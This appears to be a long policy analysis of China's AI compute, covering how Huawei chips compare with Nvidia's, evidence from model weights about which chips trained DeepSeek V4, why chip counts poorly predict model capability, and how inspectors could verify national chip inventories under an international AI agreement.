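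Cunningham tested whether 16,000 Ascend chips could do the work DeepSeek needed. The chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day running V4-Pro, and more running the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek's revenue and prices imply that paying customers use roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The fleet could therefore plausibly handle much of DeepSeek's inference and post-training, since post-training often consists mainly of generating answers.

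The number of chips does not rule out pre-training on Ascends either. V4-Pro has about as many total parameters as LongCat-2.0. If it needed the same 10^25 FLOP, 16,000 910Cs could have pre-trained it in about 54 days under the assumptions used for LongCat. But Liang mentioned the 950 series, and Huawei planned to release the first of those chips only in early 2026, which would have been very late for pre-training a model that came out in April.

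Other developers have shown that post-training V4 on Huawei chips is possible. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all the parameters of V4 models on Ascends. China AI Dispatch's *The Last Dependency* reports that the team, which included a division of Huawei, used about 1,000 910Cs for V4-Pro. Those chips would have had enough memory, since common training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter, or 26 terabytes for this model, and 1,000 910Cs have 128 terabytes. But this was a separate project after V4's release, so it is not evidence of what DeepSeek did.

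### Traces of Blackwell chips

The American official offered no public evidence for the Blackwell accusation. After the December 2025 report that Blackwells had been smuggled to DeepSeek, Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the report and called such smuggling "farfetched", but added that it would pursue any tip. A later accusation, against a different company, was more specific. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell, and using others in Thailand.

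Unemployment Labs published technical evidence about DeepSeek in November 2026, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, a program fills the model with pseudo-random numbers, which can depend on the kind of chip that generates them. Training changes these numbers but can leave traces of them in the published weights. Unemployment Labs recovered such traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them.

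Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper chips. For V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

This is much better evidence than an anonymous accusation, because other people can download the weights and repeat the test. It also adds to the official's statement, because it comes from a different source. But the match shows only which chip generated the starting values, which takes very little computing. In principle, DeepSeek could have done that on one Blackwell and then trained V4 on other chips. Unemployment Labs accepts that its evidence supports the claim that V4 was trained on Blackwells but doesn't prove it.

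Still, developers would normally create a model on the cluster that will train it, and it would be odd for several companies to switch to Blackwells only for this first step. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Blackwells and used Ascends for inference and perhaps some post-training, in which case every statement in the table could be true.

A match in the weights cannot show where the chips were or how many DeepSeek used. DeepSeek might have used smuggled Blackwells in China or rented some abroad, so a match does not prove smuggling. The method may also stop working now that it is public, since a developer that wants to hide which chips it used could generate the starting values on another kind of chip.

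### Why rated speed misleads

Liang reportedly described DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips as equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells, a ratio of four to one. Cunningham found that this was reasonable for some purposes but far too generous to Huawei for others:

| Measure | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Rated arithmetic speed and actual inference | 3–5 |
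| Actual training of leading models | 8–10 |

Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, which inference often depends on. Training depends more on arithmetic speed. It also requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging results, so a slow connection or one failed machine can stall many others. For training, DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would match only about 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

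Some of the gap comes from number formats. DeepSeek trains with an 8-bit number format that the 910C does not support directly, so it cannot get the format's full benefit on that chip. Software is another cause. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's programming tools unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to big customers to keep their systems running.

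Even a measured speed can be ambiguous. Blablová and Rahman cite a test by DeepSeek in which a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. They take 60% of the H100's rated 989 teraflops and conclude that the 910C delivered 593, or about 80% of its own rating. But they note that an H100 delivers only 700 to 750 teraflops in practice. If DeepSeek was comparing measured speeds, the 910C delivered 420 to 450 teraflops, or less than 60% of its rating.

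The estimate of 8 to 10 comes from one analyst's model, but comparing LongCat-2.0 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on it. An H800's rated speed is 2.6 times a 910B's. By the companies' figures, V3's H800s delivered about 327 teraflops each and LongCat's chips about 67, a ratio of almost 5, which is nearly twice the ratio of the rated speeds. Part of the difference may be due to DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic, and the ratio would be smaller if Meituan's cluster processed well over a trillion tokens a day.

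Estimates of China's computing power that rely on rated speeds therefore probably overstate how much training Huawei's chips can do. ChinaTalk counts the 650,000 910Cs in its estimate as equivalent to 499,000 Nvidia H100s. If the 910Cs lose as much speed in practice as LongCat's chips apparently did, they could do about as much training as 270,000 H100s. The correction would be smaller for inference, because the speed of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's in that work is closer to what their ratings imply.

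## Why hardware is a poor measure of capability

Even an exact count of China's chips, corrected for how fast they run in practice, would not show what Chinese AI systems can do. Hardware and capability are connected, but a developer can make up for a lack of chips in several ways, and can also waste many of the chips it has.

### The case for counting chips

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which has improved results across a range of tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

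The United States and China fit this pattern. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average.

Epoch AI measures capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. A statistical model estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each test is, so AI models can be compared even if they were given different tests.

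Chinese models' lag behind the US frontier seems to have shrunk in 2026, but its size depends on the test. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated it in two ways for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Britain's AI Security Institute measures it for hacking skills in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December, Martin (2026) reported the institute's latest overall figure in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. That figure is for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the strongest of these are now Chinese.

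| What was compared | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK AISI's hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Best open-weight models | UK AISI's latest figure | 4–7 months |

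A shortage of compute could explain a lag of about this size. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and better methods make compute three times as effective each year, progress is equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. A country with the same methods but a seventh of the compute would then be almost nine months behind. If better methods make compute ten times as effective each year, it would be about six months behind.

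This rough calculation compares national totals, even though a single developer trains each model. American developers also have advantages in data and talent, as scaling01 points out. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of compute.

A cleaner comparison is between two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, GPT-5 and the smaller, open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute to train, though it calls this estimate speculative. GPT-5 scored nine points higher on the ECI. Frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so nine points equals roughly eight months of progress. The extra compute probably accounts for much of the difference, though OpenAI may also have kept some of its best methods for GPT-5.

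### Getting more from the same compute

The connection is much weaker between developers, and between models from different years. Epoch AI gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
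| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with little more than 1% of the compute. It came out over six months later, but better methods alone cannot explain the difference, because compute efficiency would have had to improve about 3,000-fold a year. Either Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute is far too high, or xAI got unusually little from its compute.

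DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Researchers call this kind of reduction in compute algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that better training data also contributes.

Estimates of how fast the savings accumulate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three that seem to agree. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Amodei guessed a factor of about four. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a factor of about three, but for the cost of running models, so it does little to confirm the other two.

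Newer estimates for training are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. The compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, though the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Its estimate of 60 depends partly on weights the author chose by judgement.

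The choice between these rates makes a big difference to what a chip count means:

| Annual saving | Compute needed a year later to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP | Time for a developer with a tenth of the compute to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 months |

Developers with very little hardware may benefit less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the compute savings depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for tiny models trained with 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as low as 20-fold. At the scale of 2023's leading models, most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and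 training data. Both ideas have been public for years, so they give neither country an advantage, but a country needs a lot of compute to get their full benefit.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot estimates that its changes to the model's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This gain is near the bottom of the published range, even though Moonshot has an obvious interest in reporting a large one.

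If Moonshot trained K3 on about 38 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meituan reported for LongCat-2.0, the six-times rule gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, about four times that amount. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

Even so, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) put K3 in the top tier of the world's models. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12.

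K3 was less impressive on tests that Moonshot had not chosen. As scaling01 observes, Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included nothing on hacking and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. "Frontier-class" therefore fairly describes K3's coding but not its abilities as a whole. Even so, an official who used the 10^26 threshold to decide which models deserved attention would have ignored one of the world's strongest.

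### Compute spent after pre-training

The six-times rule covers pre-training, but developers now get much of a model's capability from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer describes how Moonshot ran K3's reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes (small, isolated virtual computers).

DeepSeek's models suggest how much a developer can gain without a new, larger pre-training run. Between the March 2025 version of V3 and the release of V3.2 that December, DeepSeek's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by eight points, while Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for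 non-reasoning models.

Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, so they need more compute each time someone uses them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort. Such scores show what the model can do with plenty of time, which may be more than most users get.

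Serving a model to millions of users takes many chips, even though a single test takes very few. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so at a trillion tokens a day, K3 would use as many operations in about four months as its estimated pre-training took. Moonshot had enough chips to train a leading model but not to serve everyone who wanted it. In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling reports that the company had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked compute.

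Rated speed is an especially poor guide to how much capacity a state has to run AI agents. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. An analyst who counted only H100 equivalents would have missed much of that growth.

### Learning from a rival's model

In the purest form of distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's internal probabilities, which rivals do not share. But the developer can also train on a rival model's written answers, or use the rival model to grade the new model's work.

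Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs. Anthropic sells a competing product and the White House wants to justify its export controls, so neither is a neutral source. The blogger thezvi thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled", and scaling01 is confident that distillation has contributed something but admits that nobody outside knows how much.

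Since about autumn 2025, Chinese developers' scores have risen faster than American developers' scores, which is what large-scale distillation would produce. But scaling01 lists other explanations, including that it is easier to follow a path someone else has found and that Chinese developers have concentrated on the abilities popular tests measure. The timing is therefore weak evidence of distillation.

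Distillation probably helps a developer catch up more than get ahead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. An analyst should therefore be more surprised if a Chinese model built with few chips leads the world than if it trails by six months.

### Who uses the chips

National totals do not show how much compute any one developer has. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the estimates for the end of 2025 are:

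| Developer | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Companies had bought about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. The five developers' share would be 38% of the higher estimate and 51% of the lower one. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other work.

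OpenAI's figure is fairly firm because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres have. Google DeepMind's is much less certain. Google owned about 5 million H100e and said that about half of its computing for machine learning went to its cloud business. But that half includes some computing that business customers use to run DeepMind's models, and the other half includes work unrelated to DeepMind. If outsiders cannot estimate within a factor of two how much computing a listed American company gives its own AI lab, they are unlikely to do better for a secretive Chinese company.

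An analyst can count the chips in a building correctly and still be wrong about who uses them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. An analyst who relied on satellite images and ownership records would have credited those chips to xAI, Anthropic's competitor.

Comparisons between China and the United States also depend on how each country's chips are divided among developers. ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, 1.8 million H100e, is about the same as OpenAI's fleet. If Beijing devoted most of the country's chips to one project, that project could, on paper, have as much compute as the leading American developer. But China's chips are spread among many companies. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek was about 24,500 H100e, excluding its A100s, while OpenAI had almost 400,000.

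A developer also divides its chips among several uses. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with a huge number of chips may therefore train its best model on a small part of them.

### Testing the models themselves

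For a model that outsiders can run, tests are far better evidence of capability than chips. The joint British and American assessment of K3 in July 2026 included 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, partly because K3's overall hacking score came from this one benchmark.

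Moonshot's models improved quickly. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that by late October an updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the top American model on the Artificial Analysis index. In December UK AISI judged its hacking ability comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. K3.1 Pro took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. With so few attempts, this does not show that K3.1 Pro is better. Both models failed on the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had compromised.

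These tests differed from July's, so they do not measure exactly how much Moonshot's models improved. But nothing in the public record of China's chips would have led an analyst to expect a Chinese model to match Mythos 5 by December.

A test result is the minimum a model can do under the test conditions, because the model may do better with more time or better tools. The model may do worse in practice, since the simulated networks had no one defending them.

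Washington can test rivals' models much more easily than Beijing can. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Chinese officials checking claims about the strongest American models may therefore have to rely more on indirect evidence, including hardware.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

Published comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but staff had access to a version by 24 February. A lag calculated from announcement dates would miss those six weeks.

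The missing models matter more to a government that wants to know how long its lead will last. American models had passed K3's level about five months before it came out. But on scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. Extrapolating such a trend is risky, particularly because Chinese developers have recently been speeding up.

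In July scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished stronger models and were holding them back. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that two months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI with a score of 166, while scaling01 had put K3 at about 156. This shows how quickly a comparison of public models can go out of date, but it does not confirm the suspicion, because OpenAI might have finished GPT-6 Astra after K3's release.

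Chinese developers could be holding back models too, and outsiders have few kinds of evidence about them besides hardware. But hardware sets only a loose limit on what they could have trained. If China linked all 1.8 million H100e and ran them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they could perform about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, over 200 times the estimate for K3's pre-training. The true limit is much lower because the chips are scattered and many are Huawei's, which train models more slowly than their ratings suggest. But even 5% of the 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP would be more than ten times the estimate for K3.

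### What a chip count can rule out

A state's hardware limits how much computation it can have done. China could not have trained a model with 10^29 FLOP, because its whole estimated fleet would have needed over four years to do so. Hardware also limits how many users or AI agents a state can serve at once. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, so an analyst could reject a claim that they were processing 50 trillion.

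Estimating an upper limit on a rival's capability from its hardware also requires an assumption about how efficient its methods are. If a state had a hundredth of the frontier's compute and claimed to have the world's best model, it would need methods about 100 times as efficient as everyone else's, which would be a good reason to doubt the claim. The same shortage of compute would be a poor reason to doubt that the state had matched last year's best model, since some estimates of algorithmic progress imply that a year is almost long enough to make up the difference.

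A state's chips do not guarantee any minimum level of capability. Grok 4 had the most training compute of the five models compared earlier, but it scored below GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Only a working model can show that a state has at least a certain capability.

Hardware evidence can neither confirm nor refute some claims about capability. An analyst cannot determine from a chip count whether a model is better at hacking than at mathematics, or whether the gap between the two countries' best models is really 3 percent, as China Daily reported. In December 2026, tests showed that China's best model was at least as capable as K3.1 Pro, while China's chips would allow a training run many times larger than K3's. A secret Chinese model anywhere between those limits would be consistent with both the test results and the chip count.

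## What rivals could verify by agreement

Outside estimates of how many AI chips China has could be wrong by several hundred thousand. If China declared its chips and allowed inspections, inspectors could check a specific list for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy is easier to check, because inspectors can count the chips at declared sites but cannot visit sites that nobody has told them about.

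*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that the limited supply of chips helps inspectors check that a country's declarations are complete. If they know how many chips the country has obtained and can account for nearly all of them, few can be left for a secret project.

### Declared inventories

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed plan for such a list. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction and wants governments to halt its development. Each country would have 120 days to declare every group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power, giving their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers.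 It would then update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

With this information, inspectors could calculate a balance, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

chips made − chips exported − chips scrapped = chips that the country should declare

A country that buys foreign chips would add its imports. In an example with invented numbers, a country that imports none has made 2 million chips since the agreement began:

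| | Chips | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Exported | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Scrapped | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Declared and checked | 1,570,000 | 8,000 |

The country should have 1.6 million chips, so 30,000 seem to be missing. But the counts are imperfect. If the errors are independent and each "typical error" is one standard deviation, the combined error is:

√(20,000² + 3,000² + 5,000² + 8,000²) ≈ 22,300

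If inspectors want to accuse an honest country no more than 5% of the time, they should make an accusation only when the gap is larger than 1.64 times the combined error, or about 37,000 chips. The gap of 30,000 is therefore too small to justify one.

A country that hid exactly 37,000 chips would escape detection half the time, because counting errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. A hidden stock twice as large, about 73,000 chips, would be detected 95% of the time. That many H100s running at 40% utilisation could repeat the estimated pre-training computation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about ten days.

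Most of the error in this example comes from the production count. Halving that error would lower the smallest stock that inspectors could reliably detect from 73,000 to about 46,000. Removing it entirely would lower the figure only to about 33,000, because the other errors would remain.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium, some of which sticks to pipes and machinery. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so careful inspectors could make the random errors very small and would then have to worry mainly about false records. If the factory really made 2.1 million working chips but reported 100,000 of them as faulty, the balance would look perfect, and the country would have 100,000 secret chips. Inspectors would therefore need to see the rejects destroyed as well.

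Inspectors also have to check that the declared chips are there, but they don't need to look at every one. If 5% of the chips at a large site were missing, looking for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to look for about 300 to have the same chance of finding one. A country might try to move chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests keeping inspectors at a site permanently, and cites the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material.

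If one country suspected another of having an undeclared site, it could ask for a short-notice "challenge inspection". Under MIRI's draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China would decide whether to approve such inspections. The council would generally act by consensus, so either country might be able to block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but the other side would still not know what was at the site.

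### Watching the factories

Inspectors would need access to a country's factories to know how many chips it has made. MIRI's draft covers the production of dies and high-bandwidth memory, as well as packaging, testing and assembly, and would stop production wherever inspectors could not monitor it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

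One precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of certain missile factories, where they could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. But a missile needs a large vehicle, while many AI chips fit in a suitcase, so inspectors would probably have to work inside chip factories, among valuable trade secrets.

Monitoring several stages at once makes false accounting harder. For example, Huawei and its suppliers could hide 50,000 910Cs only by removing 100,000 dies and 400,000 memory stacks from the records of different factories. This protection is weaker if one government can give orders to all the factories. It also depends on inspectors being able to recognize an AI chip. MIRI expects a large amount of high-bandwidth memory to be one of the main signs, but Huawei has already designed the 950PR to work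 without it.

The proposals also rely on there being few suppliers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote in 2024 that fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips. They also suggested tracking extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Tracking these machines would help much less in China, where SMIC has made Huawei's dies with older ones.

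An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be enough to monitor the whole supply, because TSMC is in Taiwan and the largest memory makers are in South Korea. Including Taiwan would be especially awkward because Beijing does not recognise its government. MIRI points out that Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, which might serve as a model.

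### Chips made before the agreement

Unlike the invented country, which started with no chips, a real one would start with a large stock that nobody has counted. The balance would be only as accurate as the estimate of that stock.

ChinaTalk's figures imply that roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e are in China. If China declared 1.6 million, outsiders would have no good reason to reject the number, but the declaration could omit as many as 1.1 million. That is 15 times the smallest hidden stock that inspectors could reliably detect in the hypothetical example. Even perfect monitoring of new factories would not reduce this uncertainty about existing chips.

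Smuggled chips would be the hardest to count. Beijing might hesitate to declare them because American prosecutors could use their serial numbers to trace the people who supplied them. An agreement might have to bar the use of declarations as evidence in smuggling cases. Washington would have similar reservations about declaring chips that its intelligence agencies use.

One option is to ignore the old chips and wait for them to wear out or become obsolete, which usually takes a few years. MIRI rejects this because even a small share of today's chips could train a powerful model. Its draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, it calculates how quickly a hidden cluster could reach that limit:

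| Hidden H100e | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

To find old chips, MIRI suggests collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers, interviewing data centre technicians, rewarding whistleblowers, and paying owners to hand over their chips, including broken ones. It thinks sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find this way, and that sites with 10,000 would probably be found too. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

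The draft's threshold of 16 H100e is therefore well below the size that MIRI itself is confident inspectors could find. A single cluster that small would take years to break the main limit, but the gap becomes a serious problem if a government can hide many small clusters and use them together.

Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start tracking chips before any agreement. Each year of good records reduces the number of chips that inspectors would later have to search for. American and Chinese officials could do this separately, without trusting each other.

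### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors might not have to visit every site if chips could report their locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes three ways to check that an exported chip has stayed where it should be: a visit, a video tour, and a measurement of how quickly the chip responds to a message. All three could be in use within about a year. Visits are expensive, and a dishonest owner could stage a video tour or fake it with AI.

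In the third method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most about 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. A slow reply shows much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy.

This could show that a chip that should be in Singapore is not in Beijing. It could not reliably distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border. It also cannot locate chips that are switched off, such as those a smuggler may be keeping in a warehouse or on a ship.

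A government with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use another device to answer from the approved location while the chip was somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this, and that better ones would take at least two years to develop. An alternative is to put each chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate security processor. They estimate that the cases would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit, but inspectors would need to find the chips first.

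These estimates don't really conflict with Avellar's figure of one year. Export officials can benefit from a check that only makes smuggling more expensive, but a treaty has to work against a government willing to spend billions on evading it.

China would also have to trust the devices. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chip had hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. Location checks designed in the United States would look to Beijing much like the tracking it had complained about.

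### Five proposals compared

Researchers have published five main proposals for verifying AI agreements. They differ in what they want to check and how much they think governments could do immediately:

| Proposal | What it would check | Possible now | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Unauthorised data centres and training runs | Satellites, customs data and other national methods; inspections if states allow them | Chips that report their location or use |
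| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Location of chips and size of training runs | Chip registers and physical inspections | Secure location checks (at least two years) |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, July 2025 | Use of thousands of chips for months | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work | Security features in chips and devices attached to them |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Several kinds of agreement | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on data centre computing (a few years) |
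| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Every cluster above 16 H100e | Continuous inspections, after a 120-day count | Remote monitoring of chips (two to five years) |

Wasil and colleagues wrote an early survey of ten verification methods. They described a way to evade each one, such as putting a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, and hoped that the strengths of some methods would cover the weaknesses of others. They did not estimate how small a violation the combined methods would catch.

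Scher and Thiergart moved the emphasis from data centres to chips for three reasons. First, developers may become able to train a model across many small sites, and a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Second, inspecting every data centre would be intrusive and wasteful, because AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity in 2024. Third, few companies make up the chip supply chain. The first two reasons remain strong, but the third gets weaker as China builds more of its own supply chain. Inspectors with access to Chinese factories could make up for that.

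They think a search for data centres might still work if a hidden project needed more than 50,000 chips in one place.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is about what happens to chips after inspectors find them. It describes six "layers" of evidence. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that would record the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chooses loyal staff and punishes leaks. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to cheat the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

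Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing a model needs, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty has to cover that work too. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data centre computing after a few years of serious effort, though not today. Some of the verification devices might take only several months to build, but installing them everywhere would take much longer.

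MIRI's draft is the most ambitious, and MIRI believes it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. It could take effect before secure chips are available, because inspectors would have constant access to the sites. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not determine. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, since a fixed limit on training compute does less to restrain AI capabilities as algorithms improve.

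The proposals therefore differ less over technology than over how much access governments would allow. Inspectors who can walk around a data centre at any time need fewer sophisticated devices. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The agreement among the five is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share several authors. Scher worked on three of them, Peter Barnett on both the 2024 survey and MIRI's draft, and Miles Brundage on both of the July 2025 reports. All five predate the AI models of 2026. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government with AI workers as capable as human experts could attack chip security on a scale no intelligence agency can manage today, so the estimates for secure hardware may be too optimistic.

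### When inspectors learn too much

States need enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying with an agreement, but that transparency can also expose weaknesses in the rival that they could exploit in a war. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) traces this argument to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to explain why arms control is so rare.

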